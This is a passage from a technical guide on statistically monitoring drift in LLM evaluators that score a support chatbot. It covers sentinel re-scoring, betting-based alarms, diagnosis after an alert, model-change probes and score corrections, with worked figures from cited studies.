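Each criterion that the evaluator scores separately has two wealths, one for each direction. The alarm sounds when any wealth reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With five criteria and an α of 0.1, there are ten wealths and the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100.

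A threshold of 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% for each wealth. If the evaluator hasn't changed, g averages q, so each factor averages 1 and the expected wealth stays at 1. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 100. Stopping early can't make fair bets profitable, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If p is the chance of ever reaching 100, then 100 × p can't exceed 1, so p is at most 1%. This is Ville's inequality. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that it holds however long the game goes on. With ten wealths, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

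The proof requires a correct baseline and cases drawn at random, but not a set of unchanged streams for tuning the threshold or scores that follow a bell curve.

The actual rate is usually below the limit. On each dataset, 2 of 60 unchanged streams gave a false alarm, or 3%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the difference. It arises partly because wealth often jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, and partly because some gamblers still hold money when monitoring ends. The ten wealths also overlap, so adding up their separate chances of a false alarm overstates the total. Two false alarms in 60 are compatible with a true rate of up to 11.5%, so the proof is better evidence here than the measurement.

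### The verdict rule and the guard window

The live monitor uses a cheap evaluator to score every item and a strong one to score a random 30%. The strong evaluator is the one being checked for drift, and the monitor uses its scores to correct the cheap one's errors. For each combination of topic and criterion, the monitor uses a betting test to check whether the average has fallen more than 5 points (on a 100-point scale) below its usual level. With six topics and five criteria, the test's threshold is 6 × 5 / 0.1 = 300.

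Meanwhile, the strong evaluator re-scores one randomly chosen sentinel case after every five live items.

The guard window, W, is how many live items the company waits after a live alarm before it concludes that the product has changed.

| Live alarm | Sentinel alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Evaluator |
| Yes | Earlier, or up to W items later | Evaluator |
| Yes | More than W items later, or never | Product |

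Suppose W is 300 items and the live monitor alarms at item 800. If the sentinel monitor alarms by item 1,100, the verdict is a changed evaluator. Otherwise, the verdict is a changed product. At 500 replies a day, waiting for 300 items takes about 14 hours.

The sentinel alarm takes priority because a worse chatbot can't affect the fixed cases. If only the product has changed, the chance of a false sentinel alarm, and so of a wrong "evaluator" verdict, is at most 10%, however wide the window is. If nothing has changed, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 20%, since either monitor could give a false alarm.

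A "product" verdict means that live scores have fallen and the sentinel cases haven't revealed a change in the evaluator. The product itself may not have changed, because a shift in what customers ask about can also lower live scores without affecting the sentinel results.

### Why the sentinel monitor must be fast

No similar limit applies when the evaluator has changed. A harsher evaluator lowers both live and sentinel scores. If the live monitor alarms first and the sentinel monitor takes more than W further items to alarm, the verdict is "product", and the company may roll back a chatbot that was working properly.

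The proof shows only that this mistake is exactly as likely as the alarms coming in that order. A wider window or more frequent re-scoring makes the mistake less likely, and a more sensitive live monitor makes it more likely. Li nonetheless writes that evaluator drift "is never silently charged to the system", and the conclusion describes a guarantee that keeps such errors below α.

Li's experiments show that a monitor can mistake a changed evaluator for a changed product. Li lowered the evaluator's scores by 25 points, left the product unchanged, and used a guard window of 50 items. With 50 sentinel cases and one re-scored every 20 items, the verdict was wrongly "product" in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other. With 200 cases and one re-scored every five items, it was wrong in none of the 60 runs on the first dataset and 5 on the second.

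Improving only the live monitor can therefore increase wrong "product" verdicts. In a related experiment with 30 runs per setup, their share rose from 3% to 33% as the live monitor became more powerful and the sentinel schedule stayed the same.

A rough calculation shows how many re-scores the company needs. With a well-chosen stake, the natural logarithm of the wealth grows at each re-score by about:

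shift² / (2 × (standard deviation² + shift²))

Suppose the evaluator's gaps from the human labels have a standard deviation of 25 points and the evaluator shifts by 7 points. The growth per re-score is 49 / (2 × (625 + 49)), or 0.036. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, and dividing it by the growth gives about 127 re-scores before an alarm. That takes about 630 live items if the evaluator is re-scored every five items, but more than 2,500 if it is re-scored every 20.

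The formula doesn't include the number of sentinel cases. Li argues that a larger set also speeds up detection, but the monitor re-scores one random case at a time regardless of the set's size, and the experiments increased the size and the frequency together, so they can't separate the two effects. A larger set is useful mainly because it covers more kinds of material.

The company could detect the change sooner, without human labels, by comparing each score with the evaluator's own accepted score for that case. If those differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, a 7-point shift would trigger an alarm after about 72 re-scores, even with the stake held at its maximum of 2.

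### Experiments on two datasets

Li used 1,498 chatbot replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset, which people had rated on five criteria such as helpfulness and correctness, and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, rated on four criteria. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. The main experiments had 60 runs each, with different random seeds. The main setup had 200 sentinel cases and one re-score every five items, which gives 180 re-scores after the change.

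One evaluator change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This was a deliberate switch to a smaller model, although Li calls it a silent version bump. The new evaluator gave scores up to 7 points higher on most criteria, but its correctness scores on HelpSteer2 hardly changed. The table shows how many of the 60 runs ended in an "evaluator" verdict.

| Sentinel cases | One re-score every | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
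|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 | 23 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 | 50 |

In the main setup, the median delay was 498 items (100 re-scores) on HelpSteer2 and 555 items (111 re-scores) on TL;DR, not far below the rough estimate of 127 re-scores. The smallest setup found the change only 7% of the time because it allowed 45 re-scores before the stream ended.

None of these runs gave a "product" verdict, but that was an easy test because a more generous evaluator raises live scores, and the live monitor detects only drops.

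A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered live scores, by 4 to 15 points on four of the five HelpSteer2 criteria and by 10 to 23 points on TL;DR. The prompt told the original model to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. In half the runs, the product got worse at the same time. The table shows how many runs out of 60 ended in a "product" verdict, which Li counts as an error.

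| Guard window | HelpSteer2, evaluator only | HelpSteer2, both changed | TL;DR, evaluator only | TL;DR, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 10 | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| 150 items | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 items | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The larger shift on TL;DR triggered the sentinel alarm after a median of 205 items, compared with 370 on HelpSteer2, so the live monitor rarely got far enough ahead. With the widest window, the verdict was "evaluator" in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR. (The abstract gives the second figure as 240 of 240, but the results table has only 120 runs at that window.)

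When only the product got worse, the verdict was correct in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 on TL;DR. Most of the other runs raised no alarm, but two on each dataset ended in an incorrect "evaluator" verdict. On HelpSteer2, the live monitor almost never detected declines in complexity or verbosity, or in replies about mathematics.

Li puts the cost at about 0.64 times that of having the strong evaluator score every live item. The cheap evaluator accounts for 0.125 of this, the 30% sample for 0.30 and the sentinel cases for 0.20. The cost rose to about 0.7 in the runs with the stricter prompt and the 300-item window. The support company's evaluator already scores every reply, so the company would pay only for the sentinel cases. At the paper's price of $0.00156 per call, 100 re-scores a day would cost about 16 cents a day.

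### When both change at once

If the evaluator and the product both change and both monitors alarm within the window, the verdict is "evaluator" by design. The live alarm depends on scores from the changed evaluator, so it is no longer good evidence about the product. A 6-point fall in live scores could come from an evaluator that is 6 points harsher, or from one that is 3 points harsher and a chatbot that is 3 points worse.

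The company can subtract the shift it measured on the sentinel cases and attribute the rest to the product only if the evaluator's shift is the same size on live replies. Zhang and Yang found that the shifts on fixed and ordinary material can differ a lot.

An "evaluator" verdict therefore doesn't rule out a change in the product. With the stricter prompt and the 300-item window, 53 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which both the evaluator and the product had changed ended in an "evaluator" verdict. Li counts those 53 as correct and the other seven as errors, even though the product had got worse in all 60 and the seven verdicts were half right.

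The rule also doesn't limit how much earlier the sentinel alarm can be. If the evaluator changes in March and the company doesn't set a new baseline, a live alarm in June still leads to an "evaluator" verdict. Li accepts this and advises against trusting the live monitor's verdict until the company has set a new baseline for the evaluator.

### The comparison with other detectors

Li ran the rolling test and a Page–Hinkley detector on the same sentinel results as the betting test. Page–Hinkley is related to the CUSUM chart and, like it, adds up small deviations over time. Each cell gives the HelpSteer2 result first, then the TL;DR result.

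| Detector | False alarms in unchanged streams | New model found | Stricter prompt found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling test at 5% | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The 97% for the new model on HelpSteer2 seems to conflict with the 60 of 60 reported earlier, probably because this comparison counts only alarms after the change. The rolling test alarmed before item 300 in 16 of 60 runs, and its 73% detection rate matches the other 44. Likewise, the betting test's 97% is 58 of 60, which would mean that two of its 60 alarms sounded before the change. The verdict table would count those two as successes because it ignores when the alarm sounded, so 58 of 60 is probably the fairer figure.

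The rolling test's results are a good reason to avoid an uncorrected 5% test, but not to avoid control charts, because designers set a chart's limits to give an acceptable average run length. Independent checks at the 5% level give a false alarm every 20 checks on average, while the CUSUM described earlier gives one every 465.

Page–Hinkley is a more competitive baseline. Li set its threshold using 60 separate unchanged streams, aiming for a 10% false-alarm rate, and it stayed within that rate on both datasets. However, it detected the new model in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs. It detected every 25-point shift on both datasets, but more slowly than the betting test.

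Besides the threshold, Page–Hinkley normally has an allowance, like the CUSUM's k, which it subtracts from each deviation. The largest shift from the new model was 7 points, or 0.036 on the rescaled gap, so an allowance of 0.018 would suit it and one above 0.036 would leave the detector almost unable to detect it. Li describes tuning the threshold but not the allowance, so the poor result may partly reflect a badly chosen allowance.

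No other chart was tried on the sentinel results. An appendix reports tests of Page–Hinkley and a related method, Shiryaev–Roberts, on live scores from the cheap evaluator, and both nearly always missed the decline. But those tests used replies that the cheap evaluator overrated, so its scores showed almost no sign of the decline. A fair comparison would run a CUSUM or moving average chart, designed for shifts of about this size, on the sentinel results.

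There is reason to expect such a chart to do well. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that if the distributions of scores before and after a change are known, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average run length. The betting test has the advantage of needing neither distribution. But a company with months of stable sentinel results knows the distribution before a change fairly well, and can base its estimate of the distribution afterward on the smallest shift it cares about.

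### Repeat noise and longer deployments

Li had each version of the evaluator score every item once and ran all the simulations on the saved scores. In the simulations, an unchanged evaluator therefore gives a sentinel case the same score every time. One evaluator in *LLM Judges as Raters* was that consistent at temperature 0, but many aren't. Ayyagari found that even at temperature 0, about 40% of verdicts on close calls could change between runs.

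The missing noise probably has little effect on how quickly the test detects a change. If repeated scores of the same case have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard deviation of the gaps rises from 25 to about 26, and detection takes roughly a tenth longer.

Repeat noise matters more for the baseline. With saved scores, q is exact, but a live evaluator's average varies from run to run, by about a point in Yorke's repeated runs. If the company scores 200 sentinel cases once to set the baseline, and repeat noise is 8 points, the baseline has a standard error of 8 / √200, or 0.57 points. By the growth formula, an error of that size alone could take the wealth to 100 after about 18,000 re-scores, or six months at 100 a day. Scoring the baseline cases four times each would halve the error and extend the time to about two years.

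The assumption that g averages q at every draw would also fail if noise affected many scores at once, for instance if the evaluator were harsher on some days than others. The simulated streams contain no such noise, so the false-alarm rate in a live service may be higher than their 3%.

The simulations also include only 60 re-scores before the change, whereas a company making 100 a day would have 25,000 after 250 days. If the stake depends on the average of all past deviations, as Li's description suggests, a long stable history would keep it tiny. After 127 re-scores by the changed evaluator, those would make up only 0.5% of the history, and the stake would still be far too small.

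*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the monitoring software Glide, shows a similar delay. A simulated chatbot's rate of made-up answers starts at 28%, just below the alarm threshold of 30%, and begins to climb after week 15. Running a separate test each week produces the first false alarm in week 10, before the rate has changed. A monitor that accounts for repeated checks avoids this false alarm, but it doesn't alarm until week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. It is slow because it tracks the average since launch, which the lower rates from early weeks keep down.

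Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up the wealth from all the bets. A bet that starts near the change isn't diluted by a long history from before it. This method has a weaker guarantee, however. A threshold of A ensures an average of at least A checks before a false alarm, but it doesn't limit the chance of ever having one.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that, for this kind of detector, the chance of a false alarm within m checks is at most m/A, where A is the alarm threshold. To keep the total for ten such detectors to at most 10% over 25,000 re-scores, the company would need a threshold of 2.5 million for each. Because wealth grows by multiplication, reaching 2.5 million takes only about 3.2 times as long as reaching 100. The paper also describes a version that limits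 the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Its extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so even a long stable period adds fairly little.

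## What to do after an alert

An alert gives the support company a date and the size of the shift, but not the cause. Suppose that on Monday its 50 sentinel cases average 4.2 points below baseline, past the limit of 3.4. Automatic attribution, as in *Who Drifted*, can trace the shift to the evaluator rather than the chatbot, but the company still has to find out which part of the evaluator changed and whether the change made it worse.

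If the alert comes from live scores instead, the company should run the sentinel set first. A fall in the share of outputs that pass on the first attempt could mean that the model writing them has got worse or that the evaluator has become harsher, because the evaluator decides what passes. Kong and colleagues nevertheless suggest, as a shortcut for Netflix's explanations, that a lasting fall in this share means the model has got worse, not that the evaluator has drifted.

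### Finding the cause

The company should first repeat the run. If the second run averages −0.5, the first deviation was either chance or a fault that has passed, and the company should run the set again at the same hour on later days. If the second run averages −3.9, the deviation is very unlikely to be chance. Repeating the run can't rule out a bad baseline, because both runs use the same one. If an earlier run, such as last month's, averaged close to zero, the baseline was sound.

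The company checks the logs next, because this needs no new calls to the model. It counts the missing and unreadable answers, then compares the text, settings and reported model version with the baseline's. It also runs the current parser on the raw answers saved with the baseline. If this reproduces the old scores, the parser isn't the cause.

Zhang and Yang made similar checks when Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly every research proposal the same score. All 252 answers were readable and of ordinary length, which ruled out the software as the cause. When Zhang and Yang asked the model only to list defects, it still found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones, which ruled out its reading of the proposals. The fault therefore lay in how the model turned its assessment into a number.

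After an alert, reviewers can check only the logs that the pipeline saved. Yang and colleagues had pairs of models debate their verdicts, which raised accuracy by up to 0.317. But when the software couldn't read a verdict, it recorded answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. It didn't record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

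The company then splits the deviation by topic and score band. Suppose the ten billing cases average 18 points below baseline and the other forty only 0.75 below. The standard error for ten cases is 2.5 points, so the billing drop is far larger than chance would explain. This pattern rules out a general increase in harshness and suggests a cause specific to billing, such as an edited policy text. A deviation of only two standard errors in one topic is weak evidence when the company checks ten topics.

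To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its input, the company needs the old version of the model. It runs the old version on Monday's text and the current version on the text saved with the baseline. It already has the results for the other two rows of the table.

| Model and text | Deviation if the model changed | Deviation if the text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, baseline text | 0 | 0 |
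| Old version, Monday's text | 0 | −4 |
| Current version, baseline text | −4 | 0 |
| Current version, Monday's text | −4 | −4 |

A provider can alter even a dated version, so a model that the company runs on its own machines is a safer comparison. If the old version is gone, the company can use an evaluator from another provider, provided it has been scoring the sentinel set with that evaluator all along. The company then compares the second evaluator's scores with that evaluator's own baseline. If they have fallen on the same billing cases, the cause is probably the text; otherwise, the main evaluator's model or settings probably changed.

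A second evaluator is less useful for deciding which score is right, because evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that a majority vote over five answers from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48.2% of the time on LLMBar, compared with 46.3% for a single answer. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

People therefore have to review the cases whose scores changed. The company should first rescore those cases, since the largest changes are partly noise, and add some cases whose scores didn't change. Reviewers score each reply before they see either of the evaluator's scores. Suppose the evaluator's new score is closer to the reviewers' score in 10 of 12 cases. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so the evaluator has probably improved, or the reference outputs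 have gone out of date. If the old scores are closer, the evaluator has probably got worse.

### Which decisions should wait

Until the company knows what caused the alert, it should pause decisions that depend on comparing scores with a fixed threshold or with earlier scores. These include withdrawing replies automatically, choosing between this month's chatbot and last month's, and training the chatbot on the scores.

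In the meantime, people can judge the replies that score near the pass mark. If live scores average 82 with a standard deviation of 15, about a fifth of replies score between 65 and 75. If scores have shifted only on the billing cases, the company can keep using the scores for other topics. It should keep running an evaluator that screens for disclosures of self-harm, because a faulty screen still catches some disclosures, but people should read more of the replies it passes.

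The suspect period begins after the last normal run, which may be well before the alert. A CUSUM chart can estimate when the change began, which helps the company decide how far back to rescore.

### Probes of the underlying model

Sometimes the text and settings match the baseline's but the old version is no longer available. If the company collected answers to some simple prompts while the evaluator was sound, it can still test whether the provider has changed the model.

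One option is the one-token check by Chauvin and colleagues, which can detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) from the model's log probabilities. In benchmark tests, they compared ten answers from before a possible change with ten from after it. The method averages each token's log probability within each group, then averages the gaps between the two groups across tokens. It then shuffles the 20 answers between the groups many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

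At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer answers and $332 for one that repeats benchmark questions. But the checks need log probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues got these from only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers. The checks can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a tendency to stop sooner.

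*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for log probabilities. Its method looks for prompts on which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of 0, the model gives different answers when such a prompt is repeated, and a tiny change to the model can make it give the same answer every time. Monitoring costs about a thirtieth as much as with the next cheapest method that uses only the output text.

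*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test. Relays resell access to other companies' models, and a dishonest one might substitute a cheaper model. The test uses five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because different models tend to choose different answers. It compares 50 answers to each prompt with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source, using a chi-squared test for each prompt, and combines the five results.

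An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced. More than 99.5% of the audit's decisions were correct for each of the four. The support company could use its own stored answers as the trusted source. However, Miao and colleagues tested swapping one whole model for another, so their results don't show whether the audit would detect a small update.

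The test can also raise an alarm when the model is the same but its instructions have changed. When Miao and colleagues added an instruction such as "answer in lowercase" or asked for JSON, a structured format, the test flagged an unchanged DeepSeek model in at least 99 of 100 audits. The company should therefore send the test's prompts with fixed settings and without the evaluator's own prompt.

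These probes don't measure scoring. One step of fine-tuning may shift log probabilities without changing any scores. Editing the rubric can also change every score, even if the model stays the same. If a probe detects a change but the sentinel scores are steady, an extra sentinel run is enough. If the sentinel scores have moved and a sensitive probe detects no change, the most likely causes are the prompt, settings and parser.

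### Choosing a remedy

Once the company has confirmed that the evaluator changed, it can roll it back, revise the prompt or rubric, correct the scores, or accept the new evaluator.

Rolling back is the quickest fix when the company caused the change and kept the old version. It also works after a model upgrade while the provider still offers the old model. The company should rerun the sentinel set afterwards. If the scores don't recover, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

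If the old model is no longer available, revising the prompt can help, but it may not fully restore the old scoring behavior. When Zhang and Yang reworded Mistral-Small 3.2's prompt without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of the model's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the older version's 0.94.

After an alert, Netflix plans to have a language model rewrite the rubric using cases where the evaluator and people gave different verdicts, and cases where both rejected an explanation but for different reasons. A person must then approve the new rubric, and the old one is kept for rollback. Kong and colleagues have tested this procedure only offline. For one criterion, tuning on the verdicts alone made the evaluator much worse at rejecting bad explanations in every round, and the procedure kept essentially the original rubric. The support company should likewise test any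 revision on cases it didn't use for tuning, and be ready to discard it.

The company can reasonably accept the new evaluator if reviewers prefer its scores. It then runs the sentinel set repeatedly to establish a new baseline and reconsiders the pass mark. If every score has dropped by 6 points, a mark of 64 passes the same replies that 70 used to.

Which remedy can work depends on what moved. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls on a varied set of cases, followed by three checks in this order:

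| Check | Sign of trouble | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the evaluator still tell good from bad? | More than half the scores are identical, or clean and flawed cases differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | Two versions agree less on the order than two runs of either version do | Rescore, or keep the old version |
| Has only the level changed? | More than 10% of verdicts differ | Correct the scores |

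The order of the checks is sensible, because a correction is useless if the evaluator gives everything the same score. The thresholds are less certain, because Zhang and Yang set them by convention and formalised them after seeing much of their data. The second check, if applied strictly, would also flag all three of their open-model upgrades, including the move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, which they treat as mainly a change of level.

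Reordering matters most when people act on the top of a list. When Qwen, Mistral and Gemma were upgraded, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed each time. Some of these changes also occur when the same version is run again. The upgrade added 12 percentage points to that baseline for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma.

### Correcting scores with an offset

An offset is a constant that the company adds to every score from the new version of the evaluator. To calculate it, the company scores the same replies with both versions and averages the differences. In this example, the new version scores 6 points lower on average, so the offset is +6.

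| Reply | Old score | New score | New score + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, good | 90 | 86 | 92 |
| Billing, good | 82 | 72 | 78 |
| Refund, fairly good | 76 | 74 | 80 |
| Billing, borderline | 72 | 62 | 68 |
| Password, poor | 50 | 46 | 52 |
| Refund, poor | 40 | 34 | 40 |

The offset restores the average and reduces the mean absolute difference from 6 points to 2.7, but the borderline billing reply still falls below the pass mark of 70. The good billing reply also used to score 6 points above the refund reply and now scores 2 points below it, with or without the offset. No formula that depends only on the score and always gives a higher result for a higher score can restore their original order.

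Using a separate offset for each topic would fix this example. Adding 10 to the billing scores and 4 to the rest returns the billing replies to 82 and 72 and puts the refund reply at 78. This works because topic explains the reordering. It also requires more reference cases, since each offset is estimated from only one topic's replies.

### How well corrections work

In Zhang and Yang's tests, an offset made individual scores less accurate. They used 40 fixed cases to fit formulas for predicting a proposal's new score from its old one, then tested the formulas on other proposals. Compared with no correction, an offset raised the average error from 0.83 to 0.87 points for Qwen and from 1.01 to 1.20 for Gemma. The Gemma offset was too large because scores had shifted more on the fixed cases than on the other proposals.

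A formula with a slope can produce larger errors. The old Gemma had given all the sentinel cases scores between 6 and 8. A straight line fitted to 24 of them had a slope of 2.5 and would convert an old score of 4 to −1.7. Using cases from the whole score range makes such errors less likely.

Corrections did help in another of Zhang and Yang's comparisons. GPT-5.5 gave a different verdict from GPT-5.4 on 33% of ordinary proposals, and a correction fitted on the sentinel cases reduced this to 19%.

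*LLM Judges as Raters* measured each evaluator's average gap from human scores on some Portuguese essays, then used that gap to correct the evaluator's scores on other essays. Without a correction, the typical error was 191 points out of 1,000.

| Correction | Human-scored essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
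| Matching the whole distribution | 100 | 178 |

Thirty essays gave nearly all the benefit of a hundred, but most of the error remained because it came from disagreements about individual essays, which an offset can't remove. Matching the whole distribution did worse than a plain offset, apparently because it fitted chance features of the sample.

The study also measured how often evaluators wrongly passed or failed essays at a pass mark of 600. The worst case was Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap evaluators, which wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human scores. An offset calculated from 100 essays cut this to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16% because the offset also raises the scores of weak essays. Total wrong verdicts fell from 57% to 26%, which is still too many to let an evaluator decide alone who passes. The human scores came from essay-practice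 websites, so some verdicts may count as wrong only because the human score was wrong.

One offset may not suit both weak and strong work. On average, the evaluators scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern. In a check that avoids this problem, the pattern held in two sets of English essays, disappeared in a third and reversed in a fourth. The company should plot the gap against the score before it chooses an offset.

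Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, repeated a correction every week for ten weeks. The study tracked three AI models on 240 fixed prompts, with GPT-4-turbo choosing the better of two answers. Evaluators often favour an answer because of its place in the pair. Each week, Wiese took 30 prompts for which people had scored the answers, estimated this position bias from GPT-4-turbo's choices, and subtracted it from the other comparisons:

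corrected log-odds = raw log-odds − position bias

Suppose the raw log-odds in favour of the first answer are 0.3 and the bias is 0.5. Subtracting the bias gives −0.2, so the second answer now wins. Unlike adding the same offset to every score, this correction can change the order of two answers, because it affects them differently.

When Wiese corrected position bias weekly, rank agreement with people rose from about 0.38–0.52 to 0.59–0.68 on Kendall's τ (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relationship) and varied less from week to week. The provider reported the same version of GPT-4-turbo throughout, so the study didn't test correction after a known version change. It also didn't compare weekly correction with a single correction at the start, so it doesn't show that repeating the correction helped.

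### Linking old and new scores

Suppose the company switches evaluators on 1 March, the new one is 6 points harsher, and the chatbot stays the same. A single trend line would fall from 82 to 76, and a manager might conclude that the chatbot had got worse. The company should mark the break on the chart and join the two parts only after putting both on the same scale.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the same essays appeared to get 133 points worse when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5 as the judge. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays reduced the apparent decline to 0.1 points on average. The error in a single correction was within about 13 points in either direction 95% of the time, so a linked chart can't support claims about changes much smaller than that.

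A correction also applies only to the rubric and material on which the company fitted it. In the same study, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed the evaluators' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations.

The most direct way to link the old and new scores is to rescore a sample of old replies with the new evaluator. This avoids assuming that one formula fits every reply. At the earlier price of $0.00156 per call, 400 calls cost about 62 cents. To rescore the replies, the company needs the original inputs, including the refund policy in force at the time.

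If a team fits an offset between each evaluator version and the one before it, the errors accumulate. With 200 replies and a standard deviation of 8 points, one offset has a standard error of 0.57 points, and a chain of four has a standard error of about 1.13 points. Linking every version directly to the same human-scored cases prevents this, provided the human scores are still correct.

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, offer a fixed set of 32 conversations for this purpose. They recommend matching the mean and the standard deviation:

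linked score = human mean + (score − evaluator's mean) × human SD / evaluator's SD

Suppose an evaluator's scores on the fixed set average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, while human scores average 76 with a standard deviation of 15. Rescaling the evaluator's scores to match the human mean and standard deviation changes a 60 to 76 − 10 × 15 / 10 = 61.

When Züfle and colleagues applied such links to 200 phone conversations about flight bookings, the average Wasserstein distance between different evaluators' scores for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. Still, no evaluator was better at picking the agent who had handled the task well than a rule that always chose the shorter call. That rule was right 65% of the time, while people agreed with one another 84% of the time. Similar score distributions are therefore not evidence that the scores are right.

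### When resets hide drift

Each time the company accepts a changed evaluator and resets the baseline, later checks measure only changes since the reset. Suppose the evaluator becomes 2 points more lenient every quarter, and each time someone resets the baseline because the change is within the 3-point tolerance. After two years, the evaluator is 16 points more lenient than it was at the start.

The company can prevent this by keeping the first baseline and adding up the accepted shifts. If the tolerance for the total is 3 points, the second reset would already need a decision because it would bring the total to 4. The record should include the size of each shift, the reason for accepting it and who accepted it. When the company replaces ageing cases, it should carry the running total over to the new set. It should also have people score a fresh sample before any reset that would take the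 total past the tolerance, since the evaluator may have moved towards or away from human judgement.
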